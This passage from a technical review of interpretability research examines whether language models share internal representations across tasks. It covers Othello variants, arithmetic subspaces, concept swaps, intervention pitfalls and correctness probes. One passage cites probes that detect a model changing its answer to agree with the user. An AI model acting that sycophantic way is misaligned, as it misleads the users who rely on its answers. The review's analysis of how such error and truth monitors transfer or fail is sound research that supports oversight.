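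This is good evidence that the model uses overlapping directions in both games, but such a strong edit may hide differences. The cosine between the two games' vectors is 0.67, so a vector from ordinary Othello moves the activation two thirds as far along the variant's direction as the variant's own vector of the same length would. Repeating the test with smaller edits would show whether the two vectors are equivalent.

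The angles show differences between ordinary Othello and the first variant. The two games' directions for a square differed more when the rules were more likely to give that square different colours. In the last layer, this probability explained 95% of the variation in this difference. Chawla and colleagues conclude that the model shares representations where the games agree and uses separate ones where they conflict.

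They also trained a model on ordinary Othello and a copy in which each square had a different, scrambled name. The raw cosine between the two sets of probe directions was 0.03, no better than chance. But when they applied a single fitted rotation to the activations for ordinary Othello, at any one of the first seven layers, the model predicted the matching moves in the scrambled game almost perfectly. Without the rotation, it did far worse than uniform guessing. The model represented both games the same way up to a rotation, so a direct swap would have failed.

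### Adding months and numbers

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) used DAS to compare four tasks in Llama 3.1 8B: ordinary addition and questions about months, weekdays and hours, such as "what month is six months after August?" They trained separate subspaces for each task on 3,584 pairs of prompts and tested them on 512 other pairs. Just after layer 18, the answer subspaces, which had 8 or 16 dimensions, reached an interchange accuracy of 85% for months and 94% to 98% for the other tasks.

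The overlap between the tasks' answer subspaces rose around layers 16 to 20, well above the average for 1,000 pairs of random 16-dimensional subspaces. This baseline is weak because DAS started each search within the main directions of variance, which the tasks may share. But DAS did this at every layer, so the starting point does less to explain why the overlap rose in the layers where the model computes the answer.

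Feucht and colleagues then swapped activations between tasks, using the combined answer subspaces of both. Inserting the activation for "6 + 8 =" into a question about months should make the model answer "February", because 14 − 12 = 2. At layer 18, this worked about as often as the model answers such questions correctly without intervention. In the other direction, inserting the activation for "six months after August" into an addition problem should produce 14. The model gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases and never answered with a month.

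These results are much stronger evidence of a common variable than the overlap alone. If each task stored its sum in its own subspace, copying both subspaces from an addition problem would give the model no useful information for the months task. The evidence for weekdays is weaker, because the researchers had to assume that Monday corresponds to 5 instead of 1, and they chose this value after seeing the results.

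Probes trained only on addition could also be used to change the model's answers in the other tasks. The probes predicted the sine and cosine of 2πn/T, where n is the sum and T is a period such as 2, 5 or 10. For "four months after March", n is 7, and editing the model's activations so that the probes' outputs match n = 6 should change the answer from July to June. These edits shifted the answers towards the expected ones in all four tasks, but only when scaled up tenfold, so the model probably also uses information that these probes don't capture.

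Llama also represents the months on a circle, but probes couldn't reliably find this circle at the last token until layers 22 to 25, after the model had computed the sum. A probe for the circle would find real structure that the model doesn't use to add.

### Swapping one country for another

Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) tested whether one representation of a concept serves several tasks in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each word in the model's vocabulary, the researchers calculated a vector from how much, on average, small changes to an activation affect the model's tendency to say that word, now or later. To replace France with China, they measured how much of the France and China vectors the activation contained and swapped the two amounts. They left the part of the activation perpendicular to both vectors unchanged.

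They made the same exchange at every position and across a band of middle layers, in prompts about a country's capital, language and continent. The model answered with China's capital, language and continent. Across four kinds of question about countries, with 12 swaps for each, the predicted answer became the most likely one in 42 of 48 cases.

Swaps worked less well for other concepts. Across countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded at normal strength and 101 at double strength. None of the 48 number swaps succeeded at normal strength. The researchers suggest that the model may calculate with small numbers elsewhere, or that the vectors for number words may not match its working representation of numbers. The successful swaps of sums in Llama make the second explanation plausible, although Llama is a different model.

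Another experiment in the paper shows directly that a model can perform a task without using information that can be decoded from its activations. The model performed different tasks on Spanish passages while the researchers swapped the vector for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked to name a famous author in the passage's language, the model changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When asked for the currency before the euro, it changed from the peseta to the franc. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The word "Spanish" was about equally readable from the activations in each task, so a probe would have suggested that every task used it.

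### How interventions can mislead

An edit can produce an activation that never occurs normally. Suppose two coordinates always match, so that normal activations are (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Replacing only the first coordinate of (1, 1) with that of (−1, −1) gives (−1, 1), and the model's response to this may be poor evidence of how it usually works. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that a wide variety of interventions often push activations outside their usual distribution, and that this is harmful only in some cases.

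As a control, we can measure how far each edited activation is from the nearest normal ones and check whether the effect persists for the edited activations that are closest to normal. When we remove the subspace, it is also safer to replace each activation's component in it with the average component than with zero. If projections onto a direction normally range from 5 to 7, setting them to zero changes them much more than setting them to 6.

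*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that a swap can also work through a pathway that is normally inactive. For example, suppose the first coordinate of an activation represents a concept, but later layers ignore that coordinate. The second coordinate is always zero on normal inputs, but later layers would respond if it changed. Two inputs with opposite values of the concept have activations (1, 0) and (−1, 0). If we swap their components along the diagonal direction (1, 1), the first activation becomes (0, −1). The second coordinate is now nonzero, so the output may change exactly as if the model used the concept. DAS could learn this direction because it is trained only to make swaps produce the right outputs.

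We can detect this by swapping only the part of the direction that later layers read. In the example, that part is the second coordinate, which is zero in both activations, so the swap has no effect. Swapping both coordinates gives (−1, 0), which also has no effect. If the model used the concept, at least the swap of both coordinates should have an effect.

Another control is to hold a suspected pathway at its original values during the edit. The workspace paper used this control on questions that require an unstated intermediate step, such as identifying a country before naming its capital. It split probe directions for the intermediate concept into a part built from word vectors and a remainder. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28% of cases, but in only 6% when the relevant word vectors' values were held fixed. Most of the remainder's effect therefore passed through the word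 vectors.

Finally, an edit may damage an ability that every task needs, such as following a question's format. Random subspaces with the same dimension and similar variance are one control, but they may miss this damage, so we should also test tasks that have the same format but don't depend on the concept. If removing a subspace for correct arithmetic also makes the model worse at copying a number from the question, the drop in arithmetic is weak evidence that the model was using a representation of correctness. We should count a swap as a success only if the model gives the exact answer we predicted, since general damage is much more likely to produce some other wrong answer.

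## Do models represent correctness the same way across tasks?

Language models often produce wrong answers as fluently as right ones. A probe that detects these errors is most useful if it also works on questions unlike those it was trained on. Whether it does depends on whether the model has one internal signal for correctness or many. Researchers disagree about which is true, but most results fall in between. Probes tend to transfer between similar tasks and often fail to transfer between tasks as different as trivia and arithmetic.

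Azizian and colleagues measured the practical effect of such failures. They trained probes on six datasets and used them to accept or reject a model's answers on a seventh, aiming to accept at most 30% of the wrong answers. With the default threshold, the probes accepted 34% of the wrong answers on average, and at least 69% in the worst fifth of cases. They then tried conformal prediction, which sets the threshold using examples with known labels. A version designed for several tasks accepted 9% of the wrong answers but also rejected 76% of the right ones.

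### Early evidence for a general signal

*How well do truth probes generalise?*, a 2024 forum report by mishajw, found that truth probes transfer fairly broadly between datasets in Llama 2 13B Chat. It tested about 1,500 linear probes across eight training methods, 18 datasets and ten layers. To score a probe on a new dataset, it divided the probe's accuracy by that of the best probe trained on that dataset. In the middle and later layers, 36% of probes scored above 80%, and the highest-scoring probe reached 92.8%.

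This score overstates transfer because it doesn't subtract chance accuracy. If the best probe for a two-choice dataset is 62% accurate, random guessing recovers 81% of its accuracy. The datasets also came from three earlier papers, and probes transferred best between datasets from the same paper. Each paper had its own style of prompt, so some of the transfer may reflect prompt format.

Probes trained with linear discriminant analysis, which adjusts the difference between class averages for the covariance of the activations, did better on their own training dataset than probes that used the unadjusted difference, but worse on new datasets. We would expect this if the adjustment cancels noise specific to one dataset, as in the earlier example of two tasks with the same signal but different noise. In a comment on the report, one of the three papers' authors wrote that transfer also seemed to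 improve with size among Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

### Correctness probes for seven datasets

Azizian and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion a year later. They asked Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct questions from seven datasets and used another language model to mark the answers right or wrong. Natural Questions and SimpleQA test general knowledge, TriviaQA and SQuAD provide a passage to read, and BioASQ covers biology. SVAMP contains simple arithmetic problems and GSM8K longer ones.

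The probes were logistic regressions with an L2 penalty. The main results use Qwen's last layer at the token that ends the answer. Similar patterns appeared one token earlier, at three quarters of the model's depth, and in the other two models.

Probes for TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA transferred well to one another, while those for biology and mathematics did not transfer well to or from other tasks. The cosine between two probes' weights was usually below 0.5, but it was above 0.7 for TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Pairs with a higher cosine tended to transfer better (correlation 0.59), so the cosine explained about 35% of the variation in transfer. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) also reports nearly perpendicular directions for different tasks.

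Many of these probes could share part of their direction, although Azizian and colleagues describe cosines below 0.5 as nearly orthogonal. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees. Random directions in Qwen's 3,584 dimensions have cosines with a standard deviation of about 0.017, so even a cosine of 0.2 would be about 12 standard deviations above zero. As with other overlap scores, a baseline that accounts for high-variance directions would make this less striking.

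They also conclude that the low similarity causes the poor transfer, but a correlation can't establish that. The ordinary cosine may be a poor measure of what the probes share. In the truthfulness study by Ying and colleagues, it predicted transfer much worse than the whitened cosine.

A two-dimensional map of the activations showed separate clusters for most tasks, with right and wrong answers mixed more closely within each cluster. Azizian and colleagues take this as further evidence that the representation of correctness depends on the task. But the activations can shift between tasks while the same direction still separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose right and wrong trivia answers are at (0, 1) and (0, −1), and right and wrong arithmetic answers are at (10, 1) and (10, −1). The tasks form distant clusters, yet the probe (0, 1) perfectly separates right from wrong answers in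 both.

### Which coordinates the probes use

To find out which coordinates matter, Azizian and colleagues trained a second set of probes with an L1 penalty, which penalizes the sum of the weights' absolute values and drives many weights to exactly zero. These sparse probes performed about as well as the originals. The coordinates they used overlapped by more than 30% between TriviaQA and Natural Questions, but by less than 15% for most other pairs.

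Sparse probes for two tasks can have low overlap even if the tasks share a representation. When several coordinates carry nearly the same information, an L1 penalty tends to keep one and drop the rest, and which one it keeps can depend on small differences in the data. Two probes trained on different halves of the same dataset might therefore share few coordinates, so we need to measure their overlap before interpreting the overlap between tasks. The overlap expected by chance also depends on how sparse the probes are. If each probe used a random 10% of the coordinates, on average 10% of the coordinates used by one would also be used by the other.

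### Combining the probes

Azizian and colleagues also trained a linear probe on six of their seven datasets and tested it on the one they left out. Whichever dataset they left out, this probe did substantially worse than a probe trained on that dataset. They also trained a more flexible classifier on the same six datasets, made of 16 small neural networks and a component that chooses among them. It did no better than the linear probe, even when the researchers used results on the left-out dataset to choose its settings.

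In another test, they restricted the probe for the seventh dataset to weighted sums of the other six probes:

θ = α₁θ₁ + … + α₆θ₆,

where θ₁ to θ₆ are the other probes' weight vectors. They learned the six coefficients and a constant from the seventh dataset's labels. This amounts to projecting the activations onto the combined rowspace of the six probes and training a new probe there, so it measures rowspace information. The restricted probe did worse than one that could use the whole activation.

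This is better evidence of separate signals than the cosines, because refitting can correct a reversed sign, a wrong threshold or a poor mixture of the six directions. However, part of the unrestricted probe's advantage may come from clues that have little to do with judging an answer, such as which kinds of question in that dataset are hard. A random six-dimensional subspace would also be a useful baseline for measuring how much information the six probes share with the seventh task.

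A probe trained on all seven datasets performed about as well as the simple sum of the seven separate probes, and both came close to the separate probes' performance. The success of the sum is compatible with one shared signal as well as with seven separate ones. Azizian and colleagues argue that the separate directions must be nearly orthogonal, because similar directions would have interfered with each other in the sum. But vectors interfere when they point in opposing directions. Adding seven identical vectors only produces a longer vector in the same direction, which would work equally well on every task.

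### Uncertainty in sixteen datasets

Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025), in *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, found even less similarity between directions. They trained logistic regression probes to predict, before a model answers, whether its answer will be correct. Their 16 datasets included factual questions, science, common sense, mathematics and programming. In Llama 3.1 8B, most directions were nearly perpendicular to each other, and probes often did little better than chance on datasets they weren't trained on.

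There were exceptions within two groups, factual questions and mathematics. In Qwen 2.5 7B, for example, probes for each of three sets of mathematical word problems also worked on the other two. This agrees with the clusters of related tasks that Azizian and colleagues found.

The near-zero cosines are hard to interpret because many of the probes were weak. Even at the best layer for each dataset, Llama's probes were only 58% to 76% accurate on their own datasets. Without split-half scores, we can't tell how much of the dissimilarity is noise.

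A probe that reads the activation before the answer has to predict success from the question and whatever the model has already computed, since there is no finished answer to check. Signs of difficulty may differ between tasks, such as rare names in trivia and large numbers in arithmetic. The directions that predict success could therefore differ between tasks even if the model has a common signal for whether an answer it has already given is correct.

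Cohen and colleagues found that probes transferred better in models trained to follow instructions. Ying and colleagues found the opposite effect when they tested whether probes trained on ordinary true and false statements could detect when a model changed its answer to agree with the user. The AUROC was 0.74 in the base versions of both Llama 70B and 8B, but 0.62 and 0.59, respectively, in their chat versions. Post-training may make the signals for ordinary errors more similar to each other while making the signal for sycophantic answers less similar to them.

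### Learning a direction from several datasets

*The Confidence Manifold* also found poor transfer from a single dataset, but much better transfer from several. It studied 11 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. The researchers supplied a correct and an incorrect answer to each question, rather than letting the model answer freely, and read the activation at the last token.

On TruthfulQA, the probes had an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.97. In the eight models used to test transfer, the same kind of probe averaged only 0.39 to 0.66 on three other datasets, which cover science, common sense and fact checking. When the researchers trained probes on several datasets and tested them on another, the average rose to between 0.73 and 0.91 in the five instruction-tuned models. The three GPT-2 models improved by at most 5.2 points. They are also smaller than the other models, so the experiment can't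 separate the effect of size from that of instruction tuning, which they lack.

These results are compatible with a shared direction that takes more than one dataset to find. As with the annotation tasks, testing on a dataset left out of training makes it less likely that a simple sum of task-specific directions explains the results.

Probes trained on TruthfulQA had an AUROC of 0.18 to 0.47 on the fifth dataset, HaluEval, while new probes trained on HaluEval reached 0.99. The paper reports an absolute cosine of 0.08 between the two directions and concludes that they differ. But an AUROC of 0.18 becomes 0.82 if we reverse the probe's sign, so in at least one model the TruthfulQA probe's rowspace contains a lot of information about HaluEval's labels. That information could come from a confound, such as answer length, that is associated with correct answers in one dataset and wrong answers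 in the other.

Ying and colleagues found a similar reversal when they instructed a model to imitate a dishonest speaker. In their dataset, a true statement counts as a lie because it violates the instruction. A probe trained on these labels had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary statements, or 0.72 with its sign reversed. A probe that detects truth would behave this way, because the labels reverse the usual relationship between truth and lying.

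*The Confidence Manifold* also tested whether models use the correctness direction. Adding multiples of it to the activations of Qwen2 7B changed the error rate on TruthfulQA from 56% to as low as 52% or as high as 61%, depending on the multiple. Adding random or perpendicular directions changed it by less than one percentage point. The correctness direction therefore affects the model's answers on TruthfulQA, but the paper didn't test whether a direction learned from one dataset has the same effect on another.

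### Does a model know whether it will succeed?

Sanyal, Pandey and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence is Not Competence*, describe a "solvability belief" that generalises across mathematics, code, planning and logic. They trained probes on the last token of the prompt to predict whether a model would solve the problem. Their main dataset had 423 solved and 423 unsolved problems, matched for topic and length. In Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 24B, the probes' accuracy peaked at 70% to 75%, and nonlinear probes did no better.

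Sanyal and colleagues fitted a separate steering vector to each domain's dataset, so their results show that solvability is decodable in several domains, but not that one direction works in all of them. Matching the topics in the main dataset stops a probe from succeeding just by recognising easy topics, but the probe could still combine several topic-specific directions.

Steering changed the probe's prediction but not the model's performance. On hard mathematics problems, adding the vector raised the probe's predicted probability of success from 0.04 to 0.97, but the model's accuracy stayed at 8.4%. Steering in the opposite direction on problems the model could solve only changed its accuracy from 91.3% to 91.2%.

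Adding αw to the activation is guaranteed to change the probe's prediction, because it raises the score w·h by α‖w‖² whether or not the model uses that direction. The stable accuracy shows that this edit doesn't change the model's ability to solve problems, but we might not expect a confidence signal to affect that ability. Such a signal could instead affect whether the model expresses doubt or asks for help.

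*Reusable Uncertainty Representations Support Metacognitive Behavior in Llama-3.3-70B* (2026) tested this possibility by looking for directions related to the model's uncertainty on factual multiple-choice questions. This uncertainty was calculated from the scores the model gave to the answer options. The directions transferred to other datasets and predicted the model's stated confidence and its decisions to delegate a question. Steering the model along them changed how often it delegated.

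Removing the directions had weaker and more selective effects. The researchers conclude that the directions are sufficient to influence delegation but not uniquely necessary for it. Other directions may contain the same information, as in the earlier examples of redundancy. Steering is better evidence that the representation can influence behaviour in more than one context, although it can also activate a pathway the model normally doesn't use.

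This study concerns uncertainty, which can differ from correctness. In four models that *The Confidence Manifold* tested on common misconceptions, the spread of next-token probabilities detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.52, barely above chance, while correctness probes reached 0.80 to 0.94. On three datasets of more ordinary questions, asking Qwen2 7B whether an answer was true worked about as well as reading its activations. A shared uncertainty signal could therefore catch many errors but miss confident misconceptions.

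### One subspace for each benchmark

Kim and Lee compared both models and tasks, using 50 models from six families and three benchmarks: MMLU, MedQA (medical exam questions), and AGIEval (questions from human exams). For each model and benchmark, they extracted a low-dimensional subspace from the model's frozen activations that linearly separates correct answers. They call this the readout subspace.

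They compared these subspaces using a measure called Gram cosine. A Gram matrix lists the dot products between every pair of vectors in a set. Rotating the vectors doesn't change these dot products, so Gram matrices can be compared between models whose coordinates differ. In the standard form of such a comparison, the rows of X and Y are the projections of the same examples in two models, and the cosine between their Gram matrices is

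⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ / (‖XXᵀ‖ ‖YYᵀ‖),

where ⟨·,·⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. This equals the CKA formula given earlier, but without subtracting the means. To compare benchmarks with different questions in this way, we would need to project a common set of examples onto both subspaces.

The subspaces were very similar across models within one benchmark but nearly perpendicular across benchmarks. Subspaces for benchmarks that required similar abilities overlapped partly. Kim and Lee conclude that the geometry of the readout depends more on the benchmark than on the model.

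Part of the agreement within a benchmark may come from its labels. If two models' projections both group the examples by label, their Gram matrices will be similar even if the models reach the answers in different ways. Comparing only examples with the same label would remove this effect. MMLU includes medical questions, so comparing those with MedQA would help show whether the subspaces depend on the subject or on other features of the benchmark.

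### What the differences between studies explain

The studies use "correctness", "truth" and "uncertainty" for several labels, and they measure them at different points. The table summarises the main designs.

| Study | Label | Prompts | Activations | Probe | Comparison | Link to behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *How well do truth probes generalise?* | Statement or offered answer is true | Statements and questions with options | Last prompt token | Eight linear methods | Recovered accuracy | None |
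| Azizian and colleagues | Model's own answer is correct | Questions, some with passages, and maths problems | End of the answer | Logistic regression | Cosine, AUROC, shared coordinates | None |
| Cohen and colleagues | Model's next answer will be correct | Questions, maths and code | Before the answer | Logistic regression | Cosine, accuracy | Correlation with the model's claims to know answers |
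| Sanyal and colleagues | Model will solve the problem | Maths, logic, code and planning | Last prompt token | Logistic regression and nonlinear probes | Accuracy within datasets | Steering didn't change accuracy |
| *The Confidence Manifold* | Supplied answer is correct | Questions with supplied answers | Last token of the answer | Logistic regression and class averages | AUROC, cosine | Steering changed errors on TruthfulQA |
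| *Reusable Uncertainty Representations* | Uncertainty between answer options | Factual multiple choice | Main activations between layers | Linear directions | Transfer to datasets and behaviours | Steering changed delegation; removal had weaker effects |
| Ying and colleagues | Statement is true or honest | Statements and conversations | Average over the answer | Logistic regression | AUROC, whitened cosine | Specific directions steered better than general ones |
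| Kim and Lee | Answer is correct | Three exam benchmarks | Frozen hidden layer | Low-dimensional linear readout | Gram cosine | Probes matched or beat the model's own accuracy |

Training on several datasets worked in *The Confidence Manifold* but not for Azizian and colleagues, possibly because the two papers obtained wrong answers differently. *The Confidence Manifold* paired each TruthfulQA question with both right and wrong answers, so a question's difficulty couldn't predict the label. Azizian and colleagues labelled the model's own answers, which are more often wrong on hard questions, so their probes may have learned signs of difficulty that vary between datasets. *The Confidence Manifold* also didn't include mathematics, one of the areas where Azizian and colleagues found the least transfer.

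Thresholds can also make transfer look worse than it is. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) measured how much more accurate correctness probes were than always guessing the more common label. On new datasets, Llama's probes kept 81% of this advantage on average, which fell from 18.9 to 15.2 points. Gemma's and Qwen's probes did worse than this baseline. These probes kept their original thresholds, so their AUROC might show better transfer. But the models may really differ, in which case no single answer about whether tasks share a representation of correctness will hold for all of them.

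How well a probe transfers between two tasks can depend strongly on which task it was trained on. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), probes predicted the outcome when a model checked its own answer. A probe trained on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, had an AUROC of 0.934 on TriviaQA, close to the 0.986 of TriviaQA's own probe. The TriviaQA probe reached only 0.587 on MNLI, where MNLI's own probe scored 0.868. Averaging the two directions would suggest moderate sharing and hide how well the MNLI probe transfers.

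Azizian and colleagues, who used AUROC, found a separation between arithmetic and other tasks, as did Mehrafarin and Konstas in their study of reasoning steps. In LLaMA, probes transferred among logical, temporal, spatial, causal and linguistic tasks with average AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.75, but between arithmetic and these tasks with only 0.55 to 0.63. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so wrong thresholds can't explain this gap, although differences in difficulty might. We could test that explanation by pairing right and wrong solutions to the same arithmetic problems, training a probe on similar pairs from several other subjects, and checking whether it can tell the right arithmetic solutions from the wrong ones.

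Researchers also disagree about whether general directions affect behaviour. Steering along uncertainty directions changed delegation in Llama 3.3 70B, but in Llama 3.1 8B, the general truth direction found by Ying and colleagues slightly weakened the preference for correct answers. Both results could hold if a shared signal influences when a model expresses doubt but not which answer it chooses. To test this, researchers could learn a correctness subspace from trivia, then swap the activations in that subspace between arithmetic problems the model gets right and ones it gets wrong. If the model uses the same signal in both tasks, its stated confidence should rise on the problems it got wrong and fall on those it got right, even if its answers stay the same.
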